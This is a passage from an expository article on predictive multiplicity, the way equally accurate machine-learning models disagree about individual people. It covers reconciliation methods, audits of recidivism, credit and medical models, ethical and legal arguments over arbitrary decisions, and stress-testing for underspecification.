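The same example shows that agreement doesn't guarantee correct predictions. Classifiers a and b conflict at the corners (1, 0) and (1, 1), where a labels all 50 points positive and b labels them all negative. Half of these points are positive, so reconciliation moves both models to a probability of 50% there. The models now agree everywhere and have half their former squared error, but they still don't distinguish between the two corners, which a model using the product of the features could do. Starting from classifiers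 a and c instead would produce 50% at a different pair of corners. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees agreement but not truth.

Even after reconciliation, two models can give a person close probabilities that fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as person 8's scores did. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues in which the two models must also agree on the best action for each person.

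### Reconciling a whole set of models

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turned the idea into a procedure for 25 good models of several types. They combined three techniques:

- **Outlier correction** looks for cases whose recorded label almost all the good models contradict. It reverses those labels in the training data, and the developer retrains.
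- **Local patching** finds the labelled cases most similar to a new one. If a model mostly errs in the same direction on them, it shifts the model's prediction by the average of those errors, unless the shift would make the predictions for the similar cases worse.
- **Pairwise reconciliation** takes the two models that conflict most and finds the labelled cases on which one gives clearly higher probabilities. It moves the less accurate model towards a mixture of the true outcomes and the average of all 25 models. If this improves the predictions for those cases, it makes the same shift for new cases on which the two models conflict in the same direction.

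Pairwise reconciliation produced most of the reduction in disagreement. Across four datasets, it reduced the share of cases on which a typical pair of models differed by more than five percentage points by 91% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% compared with averaging the models. Local patching alone reduced accuracy on all four datasets. Haghighat and colleagues think this may be because they used only five similar cases.

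Outlier correction is risky when the models share a mistake. If nearly all of them predict that a certain kind of borrower will default, the method treats any repayments as recording errors and relabels those borrowers as defaulters. The retrained models will then agree even more strongly on the wrong prediction. In the experiments, outlier correction also made pairwise reconciliation less effective. On COMPAS, reconciliation alone reduced disagreement by 99.8%, but the two methods together reduced it by only 57%.

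The figures show agreement among 25 models after editing, and some of that agreement follows directly from moving the models towards their common average. The experiments did not measure whether repeating the entire procedure with new models gives the same people the same answers, which a lender would also want to know.

### Stable mistakes

Low churn means little unless the model is also accurate, since a model that approves every loan applicant has no churn. Methods that make runs agree often make them more accurate too. Co-distillation reduced churn and improved accuracy on all five image datasets tested, probably because it removed errors that single runs make by chance.

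Averaging does not remove an error that most runs share. If 40% of all possible runs would approve person 1, as two of the five models did, an ensemble of 101 models would approve this person only about 2% of the time. The mistaken rejection would then be reproducible, and an auditor who looked only for disagreement would miss it.

There are also many ways to build an ensemble, and they can disagree about the same case. Suppose five models give an applicant scores of 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.90, and approval requires at least 0.5. A majority vote rejects the applicant by three to two, but the average score of 0.63 leads to approval. With enough models, each rule would give a consistent answer across reruns, but the applicant's outcome would still depend on which rule the lender picked. Some researchers would rather randomise such decisions than arbitrarily reject the same people every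 time.

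## Counting the people whose outcome depends on the run

The lender and its ten borrowers are fictional, but researchers have audited models that make predictions about real defendants, prisoners, borrowers and patients. The share of cases they found to be affected ranges from about 1% to 73%. Much of that range arises because they counted different things. Some searched for any equally good model that would reverse a person's prediction, while others retrained a model many times and measured how often the prediction changed.

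### Predicting who will reoffend

Marx and colleagues searched the linear classifiers within one percentage point of the lowest error on eight datasets about US defendants and prisoners, predicting rearrest or failure to appear in court. The best classifiers misclassified 31% to 38% of the training cases. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people had their prediction reversed by at least one competing classifier. In the COMPAS arrest data, the share was 44%. One competing classifier there changed 17% of the training predictions and 15% of the test predictions, so the conflict was not limited to the cases used for fitting.

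In the COMPAS data on violent offences, the search found a conflicting model for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of Caucasian defendants. These are worst-case figures, so retraining would not necessarily change the predictions for that many defendants.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending from 43 features, and staff consider the result when they advise on parole and sentence conditions. Singh and Castillo wrote a program to label reoffending according to its legal definition and applied it to about 17,500 releases. They then fitted new scoring systems with whole-number weights, in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. Starting from ten random seeds, they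 searched for models that had similar error rates across groups and a training loss within one percentage point of the best found, and collected 78 of them.

The 78 models were tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, any two models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Mean pairwise disagreement was therefore 9%, and ambiguity was about 30%. The models' weights varied considerably, but their predictions conflicted mostly for people whose scores were close to the threshold.

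Singh and Castillo also prove how low the average agreement could have been. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of disagreements is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ the fractional part of μ. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / (K(K − 1)/2)

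In the table of ten borrowers, five models each make two errors, so μ = 1 and the bound is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The actual average was 0.72 because the errors were spread unevenly among the borrowers. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, the bound is 0.54. That error rate is about the test error of Singh and Castillo's basic scoring systems. The observed value of 0.91 is far higher than the bound, so the models must mostly be wrong about the same people.

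The Catalan models disagreed about 30% of people, compared with the 10% that Marx and colleagues found in their pool of logistic regressions. This comparison is fairer than one with the 44% from the full COMPAS search, because the 30% also comes from a pool of models. Singh and Castillo contrast their result with the severe multiplicity that others reported on COMPAS, and suggest that their extra requirements helped, since the limits on how features affect the score and on group differences exclude many competing models.

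They also tested a rule that gives each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models. Compared with their basic scoring systems, the rule cut the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders labelled as reoffenders) from 43% to 28%, but raised the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders missed) from 17% to 31%. Since 29% of the test group reoffended, that means about 200 fewer people wrongly labelled as reoffenders and about 80 more reoffenders missed.

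### Retraining on resampled data

Cooper and colleagues ask how often a different training sample would have changed a person's prediction. They compare 101 models, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, and usually repeat this with ten different test sets. They fix the settings and avoid random optimisers so that the differences between models come mainly from the data. They set no error tolerance, so the less accurate models count too.

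Their ensemble abstains when a case's self-consistency is below a chosen threshold, 0.75 in their experiments. At that threshold, the ensemble answers only if at least 87 of 101 models agree. The table gives the share of test cases on which it abstains.

| Data | Groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | Non-white / white | 23% / 22% | 54% / 54% | 62% / 64% |
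| Adult, income | Women / men | 2% / 4% | 11% / 28% | 18% / 38% |
| Taiwan, credit card default | Women / men | 2% / 3% | 24% / 28% | 57% / 60% |
| Texas, mortgage approval | Women / men | 1% / 1% | 28% / 27% | 36% / 34% |

The type of model matters as much as the amount of data. Even with the 576,978 applications in the Texas data, single decision trees give unstable predictions for about a third of them, compared with only 1% for logistic regression. On COMPAS, which has about 6,200 records, random forests give unstable predictions for more than half of the defendants, and their error is about 36%, compared with 33% for logistic regression. An agency could therefore avoid much of this arbitrariness by choosing logistic regression.

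The ensemble usually abstains on cases that a model would handle badly anyway. On the Adult data, random forests had an error rate close to 40% on these cases, compared with 8% on the cases that the ensemble answered and 17% for single forests on all cases.

To abstain less, Cooper and colleagues also tried "super-ensembling", in which each of the 101 members is an ensemble that decides by majority vote. With random forests on COMPAS, this reduced the abstention rate from 54% to 11%. But the error rate on the answered cases rose from about 23% to about 31%, because the super-ensemble answered many of the hard cases on which the original ensemble had abstained.

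Cooper and colleagues' rule is stricter than the one Black and colleagues use for selective ensembles, which only tests whether one answer is really more common than the other. Suppose 1,000 models split 550 to 450 on a defendant. That majority is too large to put down to chance, so a selective ensemble would give the majority's answer. But two of these models picked at random agree only about half the time, so Cooper and colleagues' ensemble would abstain.

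### How much unfairness remains after averaging

Fairness studies usually compare error rates between groups for one model or a handful. Cooper and colleagues found that these rates differ greatly from one model to the next, so a study of only a few models can find a large gap by chance. When they average over many models, they report results close to fair on almost all the standard test datasets, even without applying a method to improve fairness. For logistic regression on COMPAS, they report average gaps between non-white and white defendants of 2.1 percentage points in false positive rates and 2.4 in false negative rates.

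The warning about small studies is convincing, but the small gaps depend on how the rates are calculated. Cooper and colleagues define the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the people who did not reoffend. In their tables, however, the false positive and false negative figures add up to the total error rate (for non-white defendants, 14.7% + 18.3% = 33.0%), so they must be shares of all defendants.

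The same tables can be used to calculate error rates for each group. On average, a single logistic regression wrongly flags about 29% of non-white defendants who do not reoffend and 21% of white ones. It misses about 37% of non-white defendants who do reoffend and 53% of white ones. The gaps are 8 and 16 percentage points before super-ensembling and about 7 and 18 after it, so averaging over models has not removed them.

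On the Adult data, the calculation reverses the gap between women and men. Random forests miss about 46% of the women and 37% of the men who earn over $50,000. The published false negative figures are lower for women (5.3%) than for men (11.6%) because far fewer women than men in the data earn that much.

### Credit scores and calibration

In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) asks whether calibration makes credit models agree more. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match default rates, so that when it gives a group of borrowers a 20% risk, 20% of them default. Developers often calibrate a finished model by fitting an adjustment to its probabilities on a separate set of labelled cases.

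Cavus used nine datasets with between 1,000 and about 250,000 records. For each dataset, an automated program trained up to 20 models, including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regressions. Cavus kept every model whose AUC was within 5% of the best model's. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For each test case, Cavus then measured the share of the other models that disagreed with the best model.

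Before calibration, this share averaged 6.2% for people with the more common outcome and 13.8% for people with the rarer one, such as default. Three calibration methods reduced these averages to about 2% and 8% to 10%, respectively. Cavus uses "minority" to mean people with the rarer outcome, not a demographic group, so the result does not show that ethnic minorities face more disagreement.

Calibration probably helps because it puts the models' scores on the same scale. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so two models can rank all borrowers identically while one gives scores from 0.1 to 0.4 and the other from 0.3 to 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, they disagree about everyone whom the second model scores above 0.5. But in one dataset the common outcome is 20 times as frequent as the rare one, so calibrated models may agree mainly because they hardly ever predict the rare one.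 A lender that calibrates its models should check how many defaults they still correctly predict.

In two small datasets, with 1,000 and 1,319 records, calibration increased both the disagreement and the calibration error. The models were already well calibrated, and the adjustment was fitted on only about 200 to 260 cases. Cavus thinks the more flexible methods fitted the noise in these cases, which moved some scores across the threshold. This is plausible, but Cavus did not test it by varying the number of calibration cases within one dataset. Cavus also warns that a lender could choose the calibration method that gives a particular applicant the outcome it wants and still pass an audit of overall performance.

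### Diagnosing patients from images

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained four types of image network on five medical datasets, 50 times for each combination. All runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer.

At least one of the 50 runs disagreed with the others on 1.2% to 50% of test images, depending on the dataset. The share was lowest for blood cells, with about 12,000 training images and 99% accuracy, and highest for breast ultrasounds, with 546 training images. The ultrasound test set has 156 images, so the diagnosis depended on the run for about 78 of them. The training data never changed between runs, so these figures leave out the disagreement that training on a new sample of patients would add.

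Some of the 50 runs may also have been worse than others. Lockfisch and colleagues count two models as equally good if the confidence intervals for their error rates overlap, which is a lenient test when there are few images. For one network on the ultrasounds, the best run had 7.1% error, and a run needed an error of nearly 18% to count as worse. A stricter test uses only the images on which exactly one of two models is right. For one network on abdominal CT scans, only two runs failed the lenient test, but 43 of the 49 runs compared with the best failed the stricter one. That count is probably too high, because the best of 50 runs ranks first partly by luck.

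A larger network made predictions more stable on the datasets where it also improved accuracy. On retinal scans and ultrasounds, a larger version of one network improved accuracy by 4.4 points, and the share of images on which all retrained models gave the same diagnosis rose by 10 points for the scans and 13 for the ultrasounds. On the other three datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much.

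Lockfisch and colleagues then tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks that answer only if every member agrees and refer all other cases to a doctor. Agreement between ensembles improved on most datasets, but the ensembles answered fewer cases. On the ultrasounds, the share of images on which two ensembles gave the same answer fell for two of the four networks. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that abstaining in this way "eliminates measurable multiplicity".

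Suppose 90% of all possible runs would call a patient's tumour benign. An ensemble of five that gives a diagnosis only when its members all agree would do so for this patient 59% of the time, and would otherwise refer the patient to a doctor. Two such ensembles would almost never give opposite diagnoses, but 48% of the time one would give a diagnosis and the other would refer the patient, so chance still affects who gets a human review. Adding members makes unanimity rarer, and an ensemble of ten would give this patient a diagnosis only 35% of the time.

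On chest X-rays, the networks consistently misread some of the images, and the ensembles kept those shared errors.

### Fairness constraints and private training

In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) show that methods designed only for group fairness and accuracy can increase predictive multiplicity, so a model can score well on both while many of its individual predictions depend on the training run. They propose measuring arbitrariness alongside fairness and accuracy, and give an ensemble method that works with any fairness intervention and provably makes predictions more consistent.

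Suppose a lender must approve ten more applicants from one group to equalise approval rates, and 40 rejected applicants in that group have nearly the same score. If each run in effect picks ten of the 40 at random, two runs have a 37.5% chance of disagreeing about any one of them. Approval rates are equal in every run, so a check of group fairness would not reveal the disagreement.

Fairness requirements do not always have this effect. The 78 Catalan models all had similar error rates across groups and still agreed 91% of the time. A requirement can reduce disagreement by excluding some competing models, or increase it by forcing some people's predictions to change without determining whose. It seldom leaves only one model. Marx and colleagues compared the competing COMPAS models by the gap in accuracy between African-Americans and others, and 102 models were within one percentage point of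 the smallest gap.

Differentially private training should also increase disagreement, because it usually adds random noise to each adjustment of the weights to limit what a model can reveal about any one person's record. Suppose an applicant's score would be 0.55 without noise, the threshold is 0.5, and the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. Two runs then disagree about this applicant 27% of the time. If stronger privacy doubles the noise, they disagree 43% of the time. The developer can't solve this by publishing a fixed seed, since anyone who knew the seed could reconstruct the noise and weaken the protection. The size of the effect depends on the noise level and on how many people are close to the threshold.

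### Which groups face more disagreement

The evidence on race is mixed, even within COMPAS. The full search found conflicting models for about twice as large a share of African-American as of Caucasian defendants, but Cooper and colleagues found almost identical self-consistency for non-white and white defendants. Both results can be right. The search's models predicted violent offences, while Cooper and colleagues' models predicted any reoffending, and the two studies grouped defendants differently. They also used different measures. The search counts a defendant if even one model conflicts, but a model that retraining rarely produces hardly affects self-consistency. One group can therefore have far more defendants with a conflicting model, even if retraining rarely changes the predictions for either group.

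In the Texas mortgage data, random forests were unstable for 32% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 26% of others. The rate was 27% for both white and non-white applicants, so an audit of race alone would have missed the gap by ethnicity.

The largest gap that Cooper and colleagues found was between men and women in the Adult data, where predictions for men were much less stable. A probable reason is that only about 11% of the women in the data earn over $50,000, compared with about 31% of the men, so most models predict a low income for most women. That makes the predictions for women more consistent, but the models also wrongly predict a low income for high-earning women more often than for high-earning men.

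## Deciding what is owed to a person whose outcome depends on the run

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally accurate models, and 60 of them approve an applicant while 40 reject her. The lender happens to deploy one of the 40. All 100 come from ordinary reruns of training, so nobody had to search for a contrived model to find the disagreement. Has the lender wronged her by rejecting her, and what should it do about applicants like her?

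### Whether accuracy can justify the rejection

In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue, as Marx and colleagues do, that accuracy alone can't justify the applicant's rejection. Accuracy explains why the lender chose a model from the set of equally accurate ones, but not why it chose one that rejects her.

They also distinguish arbitrary choices from random ones. A choice is arbitrary if the lender made it without thinking, perhaps without knowing there was a choice. It is random if the lender deliberately left it to chance for a reason. Deploying whichever run finished first is arbitrary, whereas a lottery for public housing among equally needy families is random.

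The lender can't count on better models to eliminate these disagreements. Black, Raghavan and Barocas prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but real models are usually far from that point. More flexible models often gain accuracy while becoming more sensitive to chance, so the lender could make fewer errors and still have more applicants whose outcomes depend on the run.

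A legal argument that they cite themselves provides a good reply. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have an employer pick one model over an equally accurate one. Kim uses this to defend employers who choose the model with the smallest gap between groups, since the people another model would have hired had no right to be judged by it. By the same reasoning, the rejected loan applicant has no right to any of the 60 models that would approve her.

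This reply rules out a claim to the loan itself, but the applicant can still claim that the lender should have chosen its model carefully, and already having the model from one run is not a reason for choosing it.

### One lender or every lender

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that applicants have even this weaker claim. They consider what people might mean by calling a decision arbitrary, such as that it was unpredictable or followed no rule. They think the most plausible complaint is that the lender's tool serves the lender's aims worse than another tool it had reason to think better. They find this complaint odd because it implies that the lender owes applicants the efficient pursuit of its own profit. An inefficient lender wrongs an applicant only if it also, for example, breaks a promise about its criteria or counts her race against her.

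The applicant's case is weaker still by that definition. The 60 models that would approve her are no better at predicting repayment than the one that rejected her, so the lender did not choose a worse model for its own purposes.

Creel and Hellman are concerned about the same arbitrary decision being repeated across institutions. They report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same automated tool to screen job candidates. If every lender used the same model, an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by all. Being shut out of credit or work altogether is a serious harm that needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide.

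Suppose the applicant applies to five lenders. If they all use the same model, drawn from the 100, there is a 40% chance that all five reject her. If each lender draws its own model, the chance is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. She averages three approvals in both cases, but sharing a model makes rejection by all five about 40 times as likely.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas point out that multiplicity therefore gives applicants some natural protection, even if every lender cares only about accuracy. The protection disappears when lenders buy from one vendor, and it may be weak when they train separate models on the same data. Creel and Hellman give the example of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which share a tendency to rely on background textures and can mistake a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. Variety also does little for people whom most models reject. Someone approved by only five of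 the 100 models would still be turned down by all five independent lenders 77% of the time.

The case for tolerating isolated arbitrary decisions depends on a rejected applicant being able to try another lender. Ganesh and colleagues note that decisions in law and medicine are often single, high-stakes events with no equivalent alternative. A defendant can't take the same case to other courts, so one arbitrary decision can do all the harm that Creel and Hellman attribute to scale. Creel and Hellman limit their argument to fields where nothing prescribes the criteria, and they accept that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. That leaves room for stricter duties on courts and public agencies than on a lender with many competitors.

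### Five ways to handle the disputed applicant

The lender has at least five options. The table shows the applicant's chance of approval under each option before the lender trains its models, assuming that 60% of all possible runs would approve her.

| Response | Chance of approval | What it gives her | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy one model and say nothing | 60%, then the same answer every time | Nothing | No good answer if she asks why this model |
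| Deploy one model and disclose the conflict | 60%, then the same answer every time | Grounds to contest a rejection | Keeping and running other models |
| Send disputed cases to a person | Depends on the reviewer | Individual attention | Staff time |
| Let 100 models vote | About 97% | Protection from an unlucky run | More computation, and the conflict is hidden |
| Draw a model at random for each application | 60% at each draw | A fresh chance next time | More errors than voting |

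**Saying nothing** is the usual practice. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that this gives someone who applies only once the same odds as a lottery. If she were rejected and reapplied with the same details, a lottery would give her a new chance, but the lender will reject her again for no better reason than before.

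**Disclosure** tells the applicant that equally good models disagree about her case. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato argue in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) that people need this information to tell which outcomes are robust and which they could contest. Ten stored models, rather than 100, would be enough to reveal the conflict about this applicant 99% of the time. But a notice that most equally good models would have approved her is of little use unless someone will then reconsider her case. The lender must also decide how much conflict is enough to disclose.

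Meyer and colleagues recommend publishing the overall share of disputed cases as well. That would help a regulator or a company buying the model, but the applicant could not learn from it whether her own case was disputed.

**Human review** suits her case because the models are almost as divided about her as they could be. Two models picked at random from the 100 agree about her only 52% of the time. The selective ensemble described earlier would also abstain, though narrowly, because 100 fair coin flips split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 5.7% of the time.

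The number of reviews depends heavily on the model. At the abstention rates that Cooper and colleagues found on credit card data, 10,000 applications would produce about 250 reviews with logistic regression and almost 6,000 with single decision trees. With the trees, the lender would save little by using a model. Reviewers can also be arbitrary, like the hiring manager Creel and Hellman imagine, who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The lender should therefore check whether two reviewers given the same file reach the same decision. It should also make sure that somebody does the review, because abstaining on a loan application often amounts to refusing it, as Meyer and colleagues warn.

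A majority vote across runs would get this applicant her loan. If the models have class-wise calibration, it would also make fewer errors than a single run, about 40 instead of 48 for every 100 applicants like her. But an applicant approved by 40% of runs would almost certainly be rejected, and would probably never learn that the vote was close. Meyer and colleagues object that combining models hides their disagreement and makes the system harder to challenge.

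**Randomising** gives both applicants a chance. If the lender draws a new model for each application, the applicant approved by 40% of runs gets the loan 40% of the time. The lender would have to limit repeat applications, because a second try would raise the first applicant's chance from 60% to 84%. Random draws also stop lenders with the same set of models from all rejecting the same people. Lenders may benefit from this variety too. Meyer and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that companies that share recruiting software can make worse hires than if each used its own.

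Ganesh and colleagues cite Jain, Creel and Wilson, who argued in 2024 that allocating scarce resources fairly with machine learning often requires randomness, because people who don't receive the resource may also have a claim to it. Suppose the lender has money for ten loans and 20 applicants. Each of the first ten is approved by 60% of the models, and each of the other ten by 40%. Ranking applicants by this percentage gives every loan to the first ten, while a lottery weighted by it gives the other ten four loans on average. If each applicant's chance of repaying equals this percentage, about 5.2 of the ten loans are repaid on average under the lottery, compared with six under the ranking.

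The argument is stronger for a job with ten openings or a donated organ than for most loans. A bank that can lend to everyone it expects to repay has no scarce resource to ration, so rejecting some applicants by lot would benefit no one else. For the lender here, it seems better to use a vote, have people review the close cases, and notify the applicants whose cases are reviewed. Meyer and colleagues similarly suggest combining a better model with human review, which leaves fewer cases for staff.

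### What lay people consider fair

Meyer and colleagues surveyed members of the US public about these choices and analysed 358 responses. Each person read about one of eight uses of AI, including detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax, allocating airline upgrades and removing fake reviews. They rated the system's fairness, then rated it again after learning that a second, equally good model disagreed with it about some cases.

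Learning about the conflict did not lower the overall ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of whether the system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. The researchers had expected a drop because most academic writing treats multiplicity as a threat to fairness.

The respondents did care how the conflict was resolved. They chose between pairs of options, some of which carried a small extra cost. They picked a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered one, and a random outcome in only 27.9%. They tended to reject the option of ignoring the conflict, though they usually preferred it to randomising. They were fairly comfortable with training a more complex model. Support for human experts was stronger when the stakes were high. Extra cost generally made people less likely to choose an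 option, but it made no clear difference for tumour detection, access to preventive health care or job probation.

These results are weak evidence against lotteries. The survey described a good model as one that usually agreed with human experts, which makes asking an expert look like a way to get the right answer. None of the eight scenarios involved a loan. Nobody was told that the models disagreed about their own case, and Meyer and colleagues expect that telling them would have lowered the ratings. The survey does suggest that a lender using a lottery would have to explain it carefully.

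### How much fairer the chosen model can be

Multiplicity also lets the lender pick a model for reasons other than accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggest favouring models that rely on things applicants can change, so that a rejected person has a realistic way to qualify later. But most of the research concerns differences between groups.

Dai and colleagues measured how much of the gap in approval rates the lender could remove by searching the unrestricted Rashomon set. Their method chooses which predictions to reverse so that the gap narrows most for the least loss of accuracy. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 20 of 50 women. Approving one more woman narrows the gap by two percentage points, while rejecting one more man narrows it by one. Approving ten more women closes the gap. If each of those women has a 45% chance of repaying, the ten changes lower expected accuracy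 by about 0.67 percentage points.

On a German credit dataset and a health dataset, the search removed the whole gap and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On the Adult income data, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. A model picked at random from the same set was far less fair than the best one, so a lender that selects only for accuracy is unlikely to find a fair model by chance.

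The group gains because individual outcomes change. In the German data, the fairest model reversed the predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, compared with 6.2% and 5.1% for a typical random model. Dai and colleagues describe this as exposing women to more arbitrariness. But the search makes only changes that narrow the gap, so the affected women move from rejection to approval. The men who move from approval to rejection are the ones with reason to complain, and the lender can answer them with Kim's argument.

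US lenders may not be able to use this method, because it amounts to setting a separate cutoff for each group, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from considering sex or race. Legal scholars disagree about whether that rules out using sex or race to reduce a gap. A more cautious lender could train many models without this information and use it only to compare the finished models, but this worked less well. In the German data, picking the fairest of 40 random models within two points of the best accuracy would cut the gap by about 46%. In the health data, random models from the unrestricted set helped little, though ordinary logistic regressions did better.

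A search can also improve a fairness score without making the decisions fairer. Black, Raghavan and Barocas describe two credit models with identical predictions, one relying on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A lender could switch to the second and look better without changing any outcomes. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues also doubt that the Rashomon set delivers the fairness others expect from it. In their study of health care allocation, part of the problem was that every equally good model treated some qualified people as risky, so choosing among the models couldn't help those people.

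### The US argument for a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies making decisions about housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models and use them. The argument builds on disparate impact, a legal doctrine that can make a company liable for unequal outcomes even if it did not intend them. Courts apply it in three steps:

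1. The plaintiff shows that a practice gives one group worse outcomes, such as fewer loans.
2. The company shows that the practice is a business necessity, often by arguing that its model has to be this accurate.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

Multiplicity makes it likely that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap exists. If one does, the larger gap is not necessary for accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore want the company to search for such a model before deployment, rather than leave the search to plaintiffs, who rarely have the data or models they would need.

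The disparate impact doctrine has lost much of its federal support. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made enforcing it a low priority for federal agencies. Dai and colleagues argue that the order did not change the written law and that companies still risk liability. Their argument is more convincing for employment, where the statute itself covers disparate impact, than for lending. The doctrine is not in the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and entered lending law through regulations and official commentary. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from those rules, so the older commentary may no longer apply.

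The duty might not help the disputed applicant, because it concerns gaps between groups, and the least discriminatory of the 100 models could be one of the 40 that reject her.

### The EU argument for disclosing individual conflicts

Frohnapfel and colleagues find a duty more focused on individuals in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate (Article 15). Their developers must document performance for the authorities (Article 11 and Annex IV) and explain it to the organisations that use the systems (Article 13). The documentation must include the system's accuracy for "specific persons", and so must the explanation where appropriate. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably judge someone about whom equally accurate models disagree, so developers should report that disagreement.

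They recommend that developers supply a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new case. The applicant's ratio would be 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.5. If the lender had bought its model from a vendor, the vendor would supply the tool, probably with a small set of alternative models. The lender would use the tool to decide which applications need human oversight.

The legal argument is plausible but not secure. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", and a court could read it as requiring accuracy figures for groups, such as applicants over 65, rather than for each applicant. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not explain how to choose the persons. The Act also sets no limit on conflict, so a lender would have to decide whether 0.40 is too high.

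Under the original Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were late. A lender therefore needs to confirm which date applies to it. The standards are meant to define the accuracy measures and could specify whether individual conflict is one of them. Even if it is, measuring conflict would not identify an applicant whom every model wrongly rejects.

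## Testing for behaviour that accuracy does not determine

A test set contains the same kind of cases as the training data. The lender will also use its model on other kinds, such as applicants from a new region or people applying during a recession. Two training runs can produce models that are equally accurate on ordinary applicants but treat these others very differently. A developer who needs a particular behaviour in such cases has to test for it separately.

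### Mismatched data and underspecified training

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model can do well on its test set and badly in use. One is a mismatch between the training data and the task. They describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may draw the mark because of something the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model on these photographs has to use the ink. Any well-trained run would therefore share the same fault in a clinic, where the model would be used on lesions that nobody has marked yet.

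Underspecification is the other reason. Here the training data are compatible with a good model but don't favour it over bad ones. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

Early case counts determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. It is 0.2 per day both when β = 1.2 and D = 1 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10. Both pairs of values fit the early counts equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic about 1.5% of the population is infected with the first pair and 30% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same equations that they fitted, so there was no mismatch between model and data. The forecast still depended on the fitting program's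 starting value for D.

Retraining helps tell the two problems apart. Suppose the lender trains ten models, all 80% accurate, and tests them on applications from a past recession. If all ten fall to about 65%, the problem is probably in the training data, and a new seed won't help. If they range from 55% to 75%, the lender could deploy a much worse model than the same data and procedure can produce. Both problems can also occur together.

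### Retraining, then stress-testing

The procedure of D'Amour and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train the model several times, changing only the random seed or another choice that should not matter.
2. Confirm that the runs score about equally on the ordinary test set.
3. Give every run the same stress tests.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the ordinary scores.

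A stress test starts from an explicit requirement that a result could prove the model fails to meet. D'Amour and colleagues use three types:

| Type of test | What the tester does | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroups | Scores each group in the test set separately | Is the model as accurate for applicants over 65? |
| Shifted data | Uses cases from a different source or with a known change | Does it still work on applications from a recession? |
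| Altered inputs | Changes one detail of a case and compares the two answers | Does the answer change if the same person applies at night? |

A wide spread of stress test scores does not by itself show underspecification. Stress tests often contain few cases, so D'Amour and colleagues check whether the spread is larger than random errors would produce. They also check whether the runs that did best on the ordinary test also did best on the stress test. If so, the runs were not equally good.

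Retraining with new seeds produces only some of the models a developer could have ended up with. Changing other choices, such as the batch size or the learning rate, would probably reveal more variation, so D'Amour and colleagues regard their results as underestimates.

### Photographs

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues applied the procedure to two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on many more photographs, 30 times from the same starting weights. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage to the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

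| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
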